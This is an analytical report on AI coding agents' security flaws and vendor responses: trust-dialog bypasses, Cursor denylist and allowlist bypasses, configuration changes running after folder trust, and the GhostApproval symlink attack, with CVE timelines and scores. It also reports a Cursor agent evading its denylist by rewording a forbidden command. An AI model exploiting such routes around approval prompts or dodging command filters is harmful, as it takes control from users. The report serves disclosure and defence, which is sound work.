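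| Project's commands ran after the user trusted the folder, with no further prompt | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | 36 | August 29, 2025 | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6; no CVE |
| Project's commands ran before the user answered the trust question | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | 19 | October 3, 2025 | CVE-2025-59536; 8.7 |
| Claude Code sent the user's access key to an address chosen by the project before the user answered | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | 61 | January 21, 2026 | CVE-2026-21852; 5.3 |

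CVE-2025-59536 affected Claude Code versions before 1.0.111. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists it at 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.8 under version 3. According to Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the attack only required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. It needed no prompt injection, and the user didn't have to ask the agent anything.

Anthropic assigned CVEs to at least five other flaws of this kind. Some worked through ordinary developer tools that Claude Code ran at startup. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes a flaw that let a project's settings stop the trust dialog from appearing. Anthropic also accepted CVE-2026-40068, which scored 7.7 even though the attacker had to know or guess the location of a folder the victim had already trusted. It affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, according to NVD (2026). Anthropic evidently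 accepts unlikely attacks as vulnerabilities more readily than the curl developers do.

But its record is incomplete. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two more ways for code to run before the user clicked "trust", both fixed in version 2.0.71. CVELogic has no entry for a flaw fixed in that version, so Anthropic may have fixed them without a CVE. Hyrax reported another flaw, still unfixed in version 2.1.252, that ran a hostile command before the trust question appeared. This flaw is clearly a vulnerability by the standard of CVE-2025-59536.

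### The same complaint, accepted in 2025 and refused in 2026

From these cases, Anthropic's rule seems to be that Claude Code must not act before the user answers, or skip a question because it misread a command or path. Under this rule, once the user has agreed to trust a folder, whatever the project's settings do is the user's decision. Two reports about the trust dialog test this rule, because in both the user had already agreed.

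The first is the Check Point report of July 2025. The old warning dialog referred to running files "with your permission", which suggested that Claude Code would ask again, but commands in the project's settings ran as soon as the user accepted. In an advisory available through GitLab, Anthropic conceded that the warning "did not properly document" what accepting it allowed. It rewrote the warning and thanked the reporter.

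Adversa AI, a security company, reported the second case in April 2026. Its researcher Rony Utevsky found that Anthropic had replaced the earlier, clearer warning with a general safety question in Claude Code 2.1. As soon as the user pressed Enter at this question, a hostile project could start its own helper programs. The old warning had mentioned these programs and offered to leave them off. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, Anthropic's position is that trusting the folder means consenting to the project's full configuration. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* gives the same account and adds that Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment.

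The 2025 dialog implied that a second question would follow, but none did. The 2026 dialog says that Claude Code will be able to "execute files here", with no promise of a further prompt. Anthropic can therefore say that it broke a promise in the first case but only left out some detail in the second. It never assigned the first case a CVE, so it may always have seen that one as a documentation error.

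Still, the refusal is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic treated an unclear warning in 2025, as a reason for an advisory. If answering yes counts as consent to everything in the folder, the wording of the question matters a great deal, and Anthropic had made it vaguer. Adversa AI doesn't dispute the boundary but questions whether users know what they are agreeing to. Gemini CLI's dialog lists the helper programs by name, so a better dialog is possible. Anthropic's current documentation mentions a separate approval prompt for such programs and some sessions that skip it.

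User consent is an even weaker explanation when no user is present. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's tool for running Claude Code in GitHub's automation service skips the trust dialog and starts the project's helper programs automatically. The person who set up the job may never have seen a change that a stranger submitted later, which would weaken any argument from Anthropic that this person accepted the risk. Google gave a similar flaw in Gemini CLI the maximum severity score of 10.0.

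Anthropic has applied the rule to other reports. In February 2026, it marked as Informative and closed a report about files that change after the user trusts a folder (Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*). In November 2026, the Korean news site Wikitree covered a researcher's complaint that the approval window in Claude Code's VS Code extension can show a path inside the project when the real file lies elsewhere. Anthropic closed that report as Informative as well, but strengthened the terminal version, according to 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*. The rule looks weakest here, because a user who approves a change to one file hasn't agreed to a change to another, and in April Anthropic had already issued CVE-2026-39861 for a flaw in which Claude Code wrote through a link without asking.

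### Cursor's denylist and allowlist

Cursor's auto-run mode lets the agent run commands without asking, within limits the user sets. In mid-2025, users could set those limits with an allowlist or with a denylist of commands that still needed approval. Researchers at Backslash Security found at least four ways around the denylist. According to Information Security Buzz, Cursor acknowledged the problem and said it would withdraw the denylist in version 1.3. Backslash Security later wrote that Cursor had removed it.

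Cursor's denylist could fail without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on the company's forum, a user of version 1.2.1 described how the agent started a forbidden program by writing the command slightly differently.

While the denylist remained, Backslash Security advised users to switch to the allowlist, but that could be bypassed too. CVE-2025-54131, published on August 1, 2025, describes a way to run commands that weren't on the list, which Cursor fixed in the same version, 1.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) lists a score of 6.4. The attack required prompt injection and a user who had changed the default setting, in which Cursor asked about every command. Other vendors have cited both conditions when refusing reports.

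Cursor doesn't appear to have issued a CVE for the denylist, although it served the same purpose as the allowlist and failed in the same way. The most likely reason is that the allowlist could be repaired. With an allowlist, the program can ask the user about any command it can't interpret, so a command that gets through points to a specific mistake. No patch can make a denylist cover every way of writing a dangerous command. The CVE Program's exclusion for imperfect detection doesn't extend to fundamentally ineffective techniques, and Cursor came close to conceding that the denylist was one when it withdrew it. The missing CVE mattered less than it might have, because the upgrade recommended in the allowlist's CVE also removed the denylist.

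HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes another bypass, which affected the repaired allowlist from version 1.3.4 until version 2.0. The security company scored it at 9.8. In a third bypass, CVE-2026-22708, some commands built into the terminal could run without being on the list, and through them planted text could change what a trusted command did. Lisichkin's *The Agent Security Paradox* (2026) showed that this attack worked even when the allowlist was empty.

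The finder's timeline in *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)* dates the report to August 11, 2025, and the fix to January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* lists 2.3 as the fixed version and prompt injection as the attack route. The CVE came out on January 14, 156 days after the report. Check Point waited between 30 and 85 days for each of its two Claude Code CVEs.

The record of this flaw also has three different scores:

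| Source | CVSS version | Score | Reason for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lutra Security | 4.0 | 7.2 | Includes a field stating that no exploit has been reported |
| Tenable | 4.0 | 9.2 | Leaves that field out |
| CERT.hr | 3.1 | 9.8 | Treats the attack as easy |

Lutra Security's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) and Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) give the same judgements except in one optional field, which lowers the flaw's rating from Critical to High. That field's value may have been accurate when someone entered it, but Lisichkin published an account of the attack on the day the CVE appeared. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* uses the older version of CVSS and rates the attack's complexity as low, whereas the CVSS 4.0 vector rates it as high.

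Cursor described the allowlist as "best-effort", according to the finder's post, which is the closest it has come to calling the list a convenience instead of a security boundary. The phrase is an honest enough warning to customers, given three bypasses in about six months. Cursor fixed the January flaw and the CVE went ahead, so it didn't use the phrase as a reason to refuse the report. It would have been a poor reason, particularly for this flaw, because a user with an empty allowlist has asked Cursor to check every command with them first.

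GitHub assigned the CVE number, as it did for CVE-2026-40068 in Claude Code. Cursor accepted the report and published an advisory. Both of Cursor's allowlist CVEs require the agent to read planted text first, and the company's July 2026 statement seems to exclude such attacks from its bounty programme. A researcher with a new allowlist bypass can therefore cite two precedents for a CVE, but has no similar assurance of being paid.

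## Changed files in a trusted folder: a Cursor CVE and three closed reports

After a developer approves a project once, some coding agents act on later changes to its settings without asking again. Researchers reported this behavior in four products between July 2025 and February 2026. Cursor fixed it in 13 days, and the flaw received a CVE. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each closed a report of it as not being a security flaw.

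These cases are harder to judge than a misread command because the user did approve something. The dispute is over how much that approval covered.

Most of these settings start helper programs, usually servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A project can list such a program in a settings file, and the agent starts it when the developer opens the project. The attack needs no prompt injection because the model isn't involved in starting the program.

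### Cursor's 13-day fix

Cursor asked for approval before it first started a project's helper program. It then stored the approval under the program's name, as Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136*. If someone kept the name and changed the command behind it, Cursor silently ran the new command every time the developer opened the project.

The three Check Point researchers reported this on July 16, 2025, a date Tenable also gives, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on July 29. That version asks for approval again after any change to a helper program's settings, even an added space. The researchers mention no payment.

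Cursor didn't mention the flaw in its release notes, so the researchers tested the new version themselves to confirm the fix. The CVE came out on August 1, according to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. Mindgard, which presents Cursor as the example to follow, describes the fix as "on the public changelog". That slightly overstates what Cursor disclosed, since customers had to wait three days after the release to learn why the upgrade mattered.

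The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw's score as 7.2, which is High. The most likely reason it isn't higher is that the attacker needs access beforehand. The CVE record describes someone who can already write to the shared project or edit the file on the victim's machine. For an attack over the network that requires high privileges, needs no action from the victim and does full damage, the CVSS formula gives:

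Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.235

Sum with impact = 1.235 + 5.873 = 7.108, which CVSS rounds up to 7.2

The same attack would score 9.8 if it required no privileges. If the score was calculated this way, the attacker's existing access to the project lowered it by 2.6 points. The flaw still counted as a vulnerability despite that access.

### Mindgard's reports of February 2026

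Six months after Check Point published, Mindgard reported the same pattern to three other vendors within two weeks. The reasons below are Mindgard's paraphrases of the vendors' replies.

| Product | Closing label | Vendor's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Informative | Trusting a project means trusting its ongoing contents; code review is the safeguard |
| Codex | Informational / P5 | The user had already trusted the project; asking again after changes could cause approval fatigue |
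| Gemini CLI | Won't Fix (Intended Behavior) | The design ties trust to the folder |

Approval fatigue happens when people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. None of the three vendors disputed the behaviour itself.

Besides helper programs, Mindgard found nine other ways for a changed project file to take effect in Claude Code without a new approval. Some ran commands, while others leaked data or planted text for the model to read. In Codex, a project's settings could also affect the sandbox, the approval policy and the choice of model provider, so a contributor might be able to loosen the rules for when Codex asks for approval. Microsoft issued a CVE for a similar flaw in Copilot, in which the agent itself loosened the rules.

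### Does trusting a folder cover its future contents?

Together, the vendors' replies form an argument with four premises. No vendor gave all four, and the premise about contributors is only implied.

1. A user who trusts a folder accepts what it will contain later as well as what it contains now.
2. The people who can change the folder are people the project has chosen to let in.
3. Code review catches harmful changes before they reach the user.
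4. Asking again after changes would cause approval fatigue and make every prompt less useful.

If all four are true, an agent that starts a changed program without asking is working as it should. Mindgard objects to each of them.

The trust dialog appears when the folder contains a particular set of files. Mindgard argues that users think it asks only about those files, because nothing in it mentions future changes or contributors. If the vendors mean it to cover both, they should say so in the dialog.

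A vendor could reply that almost everyone who trusts a project also trusts later changes to it. Claude Code's prompt, as Adversa AI quotes it, is "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", and projects change all the time. A developer who downloads her colleagues' latest work and runs the tests is running whatever they wrote that week, and nobody calls that a flaw in the testing tool.

This is a good reply for code that the developer decides to run, but it is weaker for settings that take effect as soon as the agent opens, because the developer may not have looked at the change yet. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes an open-source maintainer who trusts their own project folder and, months later, has a queue of other people's changes to review. If the maintainer opens one of these changes in the trusted folder, the agent could start a program that nobody has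 approved yet, so reviewing the change would itself expose the maintainer to the attack.

After a user trusts a folder, more people may gain the ability to change it. In Mindgard's example, trust granted in January also covers changes by a thief who steals a colleague's access token in March and a contractor who joins in July. The user isn't told about either, and can't limit trust to particular people or dates.

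The vendors can fairly answer that the project's owners choose its contributors, and that a coding agent can't tell a good colleague from a bad one. Anyone with write access could also hide hostile code in the project's source files. But these points mainly concern how likely the attack is. The Cursor flaw required the same kind of access, which seems to have lowered its score without ruling out a CVE. In an open-source project, most users have no say in who gets write access.

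A harmful edit can change just one word in a settings file, as part of a proposed change to forty files. Mindgard doubts that reviewers would notice it, particularly if they don't know that the setting starts a program.

Developers could still learn to be suspicious of changes to agent settings. GitHub's automation service also runs commands from files in the project, and GitHub tells maintainers to be especially alert to changes in those files. But GitHub doesn't rely on review alone. The guidance Mindgard quotes also says a maintainer may have to approve an outsider's automated job before it runs.

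Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows that a project's environment settings could make Claude Code run a program from the project folder in place of a standard tool, although nothing in the settings looked like a startup command. The researchers conclude that a reviewer has to find every possible hiding place, because an attacker needs only one.

Some changes never reach a reviewer, because a package can write to a folder on the developer's machine without anyone proposing a change to the shared project. Datadog Security Labs also mentions three malicious code packages that added startup commands to Claude Code that ran whenever the developer reopened an affected project. The vendors would have a decent answer here too, since a package that can add these commands has presumably already run on the machine. The startup command lets the attacker stay longer but adds little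 new access.

OpenAI's approval-fatigue argument is mainly about safety. If agents ask too often, users will approve everything, including dangerous changes. OpenAI also said that several developer tools might each ask about the same change. Mindgard accepts that overlapping prompts are a coordination problem, but argues that projects rarely change their helper programs after setup, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week.

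It gives no measurements for this, and its proposal makes the number hard to predict. Under that proposal, the agent would store a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does) of each relevant settings file and of every script those files refer to. At the next start, the agent would compare the hashes and, if any differed, show what had changed and who had changed it, then wait for approval. Scripts probably change much more often than the list of helper programs, so a busy team could see this prompt fairly regularly.

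An agent that checks only the settings file for changes will ask for approval less often, but it will miss the change if a contributor edits only the script that the file points to. Charikov and colleagues describe Cursor's fix as responding to changes in the settings, so it may have this gap.

Microsoft requires VS Code users to confirm that they trust an MCP server before it starts, both when they add it and when its configuration changes, according to *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code*. Users who start the server directly from the settings file get no prompt. This is reasonable if they have just read the command there, but it doesn't help someone who opens the file and starts the server without reading it.

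VS Code is good evidence that asking users again is practical, but not that a product which asks only once has a vulnerability. Microsoft's own products differ on this. Adversa AI found in May 2026 that GitHub's Copilot CLI starts a project's helper programs after asking one general question about the folder.

The premise about approval fatigue seems the strongest of the four in general but the weakest in this case, because a prompt that appears only when a startup command has changed is rare compared with the prompts these agents already show, and more informative than most of them.

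### Was the Cursor flaw the same?

Mindgard says its Claude Code report matched the Cursor flaw "pattern-for-pattern". The attacker, the type of file and the damage do match. The approvals are not quite the same:

| Product | What the user approved | What could change without a new question | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor before version 1.3 | A helper program, by name | The command behind the name | CVE-2025-54136, score 7.2 |
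| Claude Code | The folder and, in some cases, a helper program | The command behind the name, and other project settings | Informative |
| Codex | The folder | The project's settings | Informational / P5 |
| Gemini CLI | The folder, after seeing its helper programs listed | The project's helper programs | Won't Fix (Intended Behavior) |

Cursor asked for approval to run one program, then ran a different command under that program's name. That broke Cursor's own approval policy, which is enough to count as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's definition. OpenAI can say it never promised that Codex would ask about individual programs. It has a reasonable case on the narrow question of whether Codex followed its trust setting as described.

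Anthropic's case is weaker because Claude Code has a separate approval for helper programs. Anthropic says Claude Code lists a program as pending until the user approves it. In Mindgard's main example for Claude Code, an already approved program kept its name while the command behind it changed. If the user had approved that program individually, the flaw is almost identical to Cursor's, and the fact that the user also trusted the folder doesn't excuse it.

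Anthropic could point out that the user may never have given the second approval. Adversa AI found that a project's own settings could approve its helper programs once the user had trusted the folder. In that case the user approved only the folder, but the separate approval then offers little protection, because the project's author can give it on the user's behalf.

Gemini CLI's case is harder to judge than Codex's because its trust dialog names the helper programs, so a careful user could believe she had approved only those programs. Google treats her approval as trust in the folder, even if the folder later lists different programs.

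If the outcome depends on how specific the question was, vendors have a reason to ask vague ones. A company that asks about each program has to ask again when the program changes, and it can avoid that duty by asking one broad question instead. Vendors might answer that any other rule would hold them to promises they never made. That would be more convincing if users could tell from the dialog how much the vendor was promising.

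Cursor might not pay for the same report today, because a changed settings file in a shared project seems to fall under the bounty exclusion in its July 2026 statement. Cursor could still fix such a flaw and publish a CVE.

### What the vendors have changed since

OpenAI has done the most to address the problem. According to *Codex CLI v0.129* (Vaughan, 2026), it released Codex 0.129.0 on May 7, 2026, about three months after the report. From that version on, Codex stores a hash of each hook, a command that the agent runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed and trusted it. Hooks that a company's administrators install are exempt. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

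This is essentially the control Mindgard had asked for, but it covers only hooks. Mindgard's report may not have influenced the change. Datadog Security Labs presumes that OpenAI was responding to the risk of malicious hooks in general.

Either way, the change undercuts OpenAI's argument about approval fatigue. A hook and a helper program can both run a stranger's command on the developer's machine, and a project can define both in the same settings file. OpenAI now interrupts the user when a hook changes, so it evidently thinks an occasional extra prompt is worth the annoyance, but it hasn't explained why a changed helper program should be treated differently.

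Datadog Security Labs reported on August 3 that Codex still started a project's helper programs as soon as the user trusted the folder, with no second review. Vaughan (2026), in *Before the First Prompt*, found on August 17 that version 0.147.0 still had no approval prompt for individual programs. Vaughan adds that these programs run outside the sandbox that confines the agent's own commands, so a changed one could do more damage than a bad command from the model.

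The hook check is also incomplete. Codex checks the hook's definition but not the script it refers to, so a contributor can rewrite the script without changing the definition. Extending the check to helper programs should be fairly easy, since Mindgard says Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration but doesn't use it to cancel old approvals.

Google's Gemini CLI has a similar check for hooks. According to Google's documentation, if a project hook's name or command changes, for example when the developer downloads a colleague's update, the program treats the hook as new and untrusted and warns the user before running it. Google gives no date for this feature, so it may be older than the February report.

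Google says that trust applies to the folder by design, but it makes an exception for hooks, apparently because of the same risk that the report describes. That makes "intended behaviour" an awkward label for the helper programs. There is no sign that Google has extended the check on hooks to helper programs.

Anthropic, which also rejected the GhostApproval report about links that redirect to other files, appears to have changed the least. Datadog Security Labs found in August that Claude Code, unlike Codex, had no review step for hooks. Anthropic has restricted what a project can do before the user trusts it, but these restrictions don't protect users who have already trusted the project. In an untrusted folder, a downloaded project can't approve its own helper programs, and since version 2.1.207 Claude Code also waits for the trust dialog before applying approvals from a local settings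 file in the folder.

Anthropic's release notes for October 30 to November 10, 2026, include several more changes to its trust rules. Users must now accept a separate trust dialog for an additional folder before that folder can add plugin sources. On Windows, Claude Code is also stricter about where it looks for the standard tools it starts itself, which should block one form of the attack that Datadog demonstrated. None of the changes in those notes makes Claude Code ask again when a trusted project's settings change.

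In the meantime, companies can protect their developers. Adversa AI recommends central settings for Claude Code that a project can't override. These settings can either turn off project-defined helper programs or allow only those on a list of names. Turning them off is safer against this attack. A list of names could repeat Cursor's original mistake, because an attacker can keep an approved name and change the command behind it.

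## GhostApproval, 2026: one report sent to six vendors

On July 8, 2026, the cloud security company Wiz published an attack that had worked on six coding agents. The attack uses a link, which looks like an ordinary file in the project but points to a different file elsewhere on the machine. When an agent edited the link, it changed the other file. In several products, the approval prompt named only the link, so a user who thought she was approving a change to the project could be giving a stranger access to her computer. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes how each vendor responded.

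One team reported nearly the same flaw to six companies within three weeks. Comparisons between vendors usually involve different flaws, found by different people in different months, so this case is about as close to a natural experiment as this subject offers. In its disclosure policy at the time, Anthropic told researchers who found a flaw in several AI services to send each company a separate report.

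### The six responses

The dates come from Wiz, except the earlier date for Cursor's fix. AWS's and Cursor's severity ratings match the scores in their CVE records, and the other ratings appear to be Wiz's own.

| Vendor and product | Reported | First reply | Fixed | Days to fix | Severity | CVE | Status on July 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augment | February 12 | February 24 | – | – | Critical | None | Acknowledged, no fix |
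| Anthropic, Claude Code | February 14 | February 15 | Disputed | – | Disputed | None | Closed as Informative |
| Google, Antigravity | February 26 | February 26 | May 22 | 85 | Critical | Google still deciding | Fixed |
| Cursor | February 27 | March 2 | June 5 (Wiz) or April 2 (release of version 3.0) | 98 or 34 | Critical | CVE-2026-50549 | Fixed |
| Cognition, Windsurf | March 2 | June 23 | – | – | Critical | None | Acknowledged, no fix |
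| AWS, Amazon Q Developer | March 5 | March 6 | May 27 | 83 | High | CVE-2026-12958 | Fixed |

Wiz writes that AWS, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw "promptly", which is generous to AWS and Google. Their fixes came about a week before the usual 90-day deadline, and AWS had fixed an Amazon Q flaw in 13 days the summer before. Wiz doesn't mention a deadline or payment, and it waited until 125 days after the last of the six reports to publish.

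Cognition took 113 days to confirm that it had received the report about Windsurf. Google had fixed Antigravity, which grew out of Windsurf's code, a month before that reply.

AWS published its CVE 27 days after its fix, while Google had not decided on one 47 days after its own. According to Arawa's *Arbitrary file write in Language Servers for AWS* (2026), AWS reserved the CVE number only on the day it published it. AWS's bulletin also covered an older Amazon Q flaw that Wiz had reported, so AWS may have waited to announce the two together. AWS marked the bulletin as requiring attention, although it told Wiz that most customers did not need to act because the faulty component updates itself. In 2025, AWS argued that a developer who opens a malicious file shares responsibility for the result, but this CVE is for a flaw whose exploitation begins when a developer opens a malicious project.

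### Three products didn't ask first

The six flaws had the same cause, but they undermined approval in different ways, as Wiz describes:

| Product | What the user saw | When the agent changed the file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the link | After approval |
| Cursor | A proposed change to the link | After approval |
| Antigravity | A prompt naming the link | After approval |
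| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button | Before the user could respond |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons | Before the user could respond |
| Augment | Nothing | Without asking |

In Amazon Q, Windsurf and Augment, the file changed before anyone had approved anything, so their vendors couldn't have used Anthropic's defence that the user said yes. This weakens the experiment, and it means AWS's CVE is no precedent for treating a misleading prompt as a vulnerability.

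Wiz's table shows that three of the six vendors had treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it, although Wiz writes that "the majority of vendors" did. Among the three vendors whose products showed an approval prompt first, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw and Anthropic rejected the report. That split is evidence against Anthropic's position, but not much of a consensus.

The severity ratings are even harder to compare. Amazon Q changed the file without waiting for an answer and was rated High. Windsurf behaved much like Amazon Q but was rated Critical. Antigravity was also rated Critical, although it asked first, though misleadingly. The ratings seem to depend more on who assigned them than on what the product did.

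### Cursor's fix came two months before its CVE

Wiz dates both Cursor's fix and its CVE to June 5. But it lists the fixed version as 3.0, which Cursor released on April 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cursor refreshes its vibe coding platform with focus on AI agents* (2026). The fix therefore came 34 days after Wiz's report, not 98.

A second research team supports the earlier date. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) says that Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks, reported two flaws to Cursor on February 19, eight days before Wiz. One involved links and has the same CVE number that Wiz lists. Cursor did not confirm to Cato that version 3.0 had fixed this flaw until June 1, 60 days after the version's release. SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws* also places both fixes in the April release.

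On February 23, Cursor rejected both of Cato's reports because its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers, one way Cato's planted text could reach the agent. Cato complained directly to Cursor's security team on February 26, and the team reopened the reports. Wiz's report arrived a day later, when Cursor's engineers were already looking at a similar problem.

This makes Cursor's response look more like Anthropic's. Both companies first rejected a report about links on threat-model grounds, Cursor in four days and Anthropic in one. Cursor reversed its decision after the researchers appealed to people above the first reviewers. Wiz's timeline shows no such appeal to Anthropic, so a second review might have changed that outcome too.

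This was a silent fix for about two months, so customers learned about it late. On release day, Henry (2026) complained on Cursor's forum that a major version had arrived with no explanation of what was new. Cursor's release notes for 3.0 list a new interface, faster display of large files and many small repairs, but do not mention a security fix. A company that wanted to put off the new interface could not have known that it was also putting off a critical patch.

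The CVE record was also published later than the 72 hours the CVE Program allows. Intruder's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) includes a June 6 social media post that gives the CVE number and describes the flaw. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) shows that GitHub, which assigned the number, did not publish the full record until June 25.

The CVE record may not cover what Wiz found. It describes Cursor failing to work out where a link leads and then writing "without approval", which matches Cato's account. In Wiz's account, the user clicked "Accept" on a change that showed the link's name. Both could have the same cause. The failure in the record occurred when the target file didn't exist yet, and Cursor would then have had only the link's name to display. If the causes are different, Wiz's version of the flaw has no CVE of its own.

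The uncertainty affects the score:

| CVE | Attack vector | User interaction | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-12958 (Amazon Q) | Local | Required (3.1), passive (4.0) | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| CVE-2026-50549 (Cursor) | Network | None | 9.8 | 9.3 |

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists the same two scores for the Amazon Q flaw. Under CVSS 3.1, the two judgements in the middle columns account for the entire two-point gap. AWS made the same choices as Microsoft for Copilot in 2025. The Cursor record lists no user interaction "beyond a benign prompt", but under FIRST's definition even an innocent request is participation. AWS's scoring is closer to that definition. The flaw as Wiz describes it involves a user clicking "Accept", so its score should probably be nearer to 7.8 as well.

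### Wiz's ties to two of the vendors

Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes, and SiliconANGLE names Google among the investors in Cursor. Three vendors look good in Wiz's account, including Google and Cursor. The only one Wiz criticises at length is Anthropic, which competes with both. Wiz doesn't mention in its post that Google owns it. The post also promotes Wiz Sensor, a Wiz product that detects this attack, so Wiz also gains if readers see the flaw as widespread and serious.

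These are good reasons to check Wiz's claims, most of which hold up. AWS and Cursor published CVEs for link flaws. Anthropic responded to Wiz's account the day before publication and disputed the timing of a warning but not the refusal. Wiz rated the flaw in Google's own product Critical. It got the date of Cursor's fix wrong, which made Cursor look slower than it was. Wiz is the only source for the date of Google's fix and for the praise that Google "engaged constructively".

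### Can a user approve a change to a file she wasn't shown?

Anthropic said it closed the report because the user had confirmed that she trusted the folder and had then explicitly approved the edit. It concluded that an attack that needs both steps "falls outside of the Claude Code threat model".

The first reason doesn't apply here. Even if trust in a folder covers whatever it may later contain, the file that changed was outside that folder. Anthropic has written in its documentation that Claude Code needs explicit permission to change files outside the folder where it started, and has called this "a clear security boundary".

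On the approval of the edit, Wiz answers that informed consent requires accurate information, and that an approval based on the wrong file name is "formally present but substantively empty". This seems right. Suppose a bank's screen asks a customer to confirm a payment to her landlord, but the money goes to someone else. We would not say she had agreed to that payment. Similarly, a user who approves a change to a project's settings file has made no decision about a file that controls who can log in to her computer.

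The approval prompt should have shown the user which file the edit would change, because whether an edit is safe depends on where it goes. A line that does nothing in one file can give a stranger access to the machine in another. Anthropic could point to its documentation, which makes users "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". That defense has some merit, because the text of the edit was on the screen and a wary developer might have wondered why it was going into a settings file. She could also have searched the folder for links before she started.

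Anthropic would have had a better defence if it had replied that the attacker gained very little. A project that the user trusts can already start programs through its settings, so someone who controls the folder hardly needs a misleading prompt. But that reasoning would make nearly every prompt in a trusted folder pointless, and Anthropic doesn't treat them that way. It has issued several CVEs for commands that ran without a prompt because of planted text, and the advisories don't limit these flaws to untrusted folders.

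One of Anthropic's CVEs is especially similar to GhostApproval. Wiz's *CVE-2026-39861* describes a Claude Code flaw that also used a link to change a file outside the project. A researcher called philts reported the flaw, which was published in April 2026 and scored 7.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 10.0 under version 3.1. Unlike in GhostApproval, Claude Code made the change "without prompting the user for confirmation", according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026). So Anthropic treats a missing prompt as a vulnerability but, at least in February, didn't treat a prompt about the wrong file as one. The two are about equally bad for the user, though the misleading prompt may be worse because it leaves her believing that she checked.

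Anthropic may also have had a written rule excluding such reports. In Armor1AI's forum thread *Claude Code CVE-2026-39861*, a commenter quotes an exclusion from the scope page of Anthropic's old disclosure programme, covering the use of "symlinks or other environment-specific settings to bypass permission prompts". (Symlinks are symbolic links, the kind used here.) The commenter says the rule excluded a similar finding in August 2025. If it was still in force in February, Anthropic had a simpler reason to close Wiz's report than the one it gave. But the rule would not establish whether the user consented, because it only covers which reports the programme handles.

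Showing the true destination only corrects a prompt the user already sees and adds no new ones, so approval fatigue, the usual objection to better prompts, doesn't apply here.

Wiz emphasises that the model had recognised the link. In its test of Claude Code, the model's written reasoning identified the file as a link to a settings file, but the approval prompt mentioned only the link's name. Wiz attributes a different quotation, word for word, to both Claude Code and Augment, which casts a little doubt on the evidence. Both products may have been running the same model, or Wiz may have mixed up its notes. This doesn't matter much, because an ordinary program can check where a link leads without using a model, as Wiz recommends.

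### When did Claude Code start to warn users?

Wiz found that Claude Code versions 2.1.173 and later work out where a link leads and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. When Wiz asked whether its report had prompted the change, it got a reply declining to comment. On July 7, Anthropic told Wiz that the reply was automatic and that the warning was older than the report. The release dates below come from Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code.

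| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 5 | Anthropic releases version 2.1.32, which it says included the warning |
| February 10 | Wiz first finds the flaw while testing coding agents; Anthropic releases 2.1.38 and 2.1.39 |
| February 13 | Anthropic releases 2.1.42, the version Wiz lists for Claude Code |
| February 14 | Wiz reports the flaw |
| February 15 | Anthropic closes the report |
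| February 19 | Anthropic releases 2.1.49, in which some prompts about file locations start to give the reason for the restriction |
| July 7 | Anthropic says the warning dates from 2.1.32 and came from an internal review |

If both companies are right about the versions, Wiz saw a prompt without a warning in a version that should have had one. The warning might not have covered the case Wiz tested, or Wiz might have tested an older version and listed the one that was current when it wrote the report.

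Two details count somewhat against Anthropic's account. Anthropic's list of changes for 2.1.32 doesn't mention links or a new warning. Anthropic also didn't mention a warning in the reply that closed the report, as Wiz quotes it, though pointing to one would have been a more natural answer than arguing about the threat model. Neither detail is decisive, because release lists can be incomplete and the person who handled the report may not have known about a ten-day-old change.

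Anthropic attributes the behaviour Wiz saw in 2.1.173 to the February 5 change, but it could have come from any of several later ones. An improvement on February 19 came five days after the report, though its description is too vague to show whether it involved links. In March, Anthropic fixed a separate bypass that used links in Claude Code's looser editing mode. By May, other researchers had shown a similar attack called SymJack, and some vendors had responded by showing where links lead, according to OffSeq's *‘SymJack’ Attack Turns AI Coding Agents Into Supply Chain Attack Delivery Systems*. Running Wiz's test on versions 2.1.31, 2.1.32 and 2.1.42 could probably identify the source, but neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

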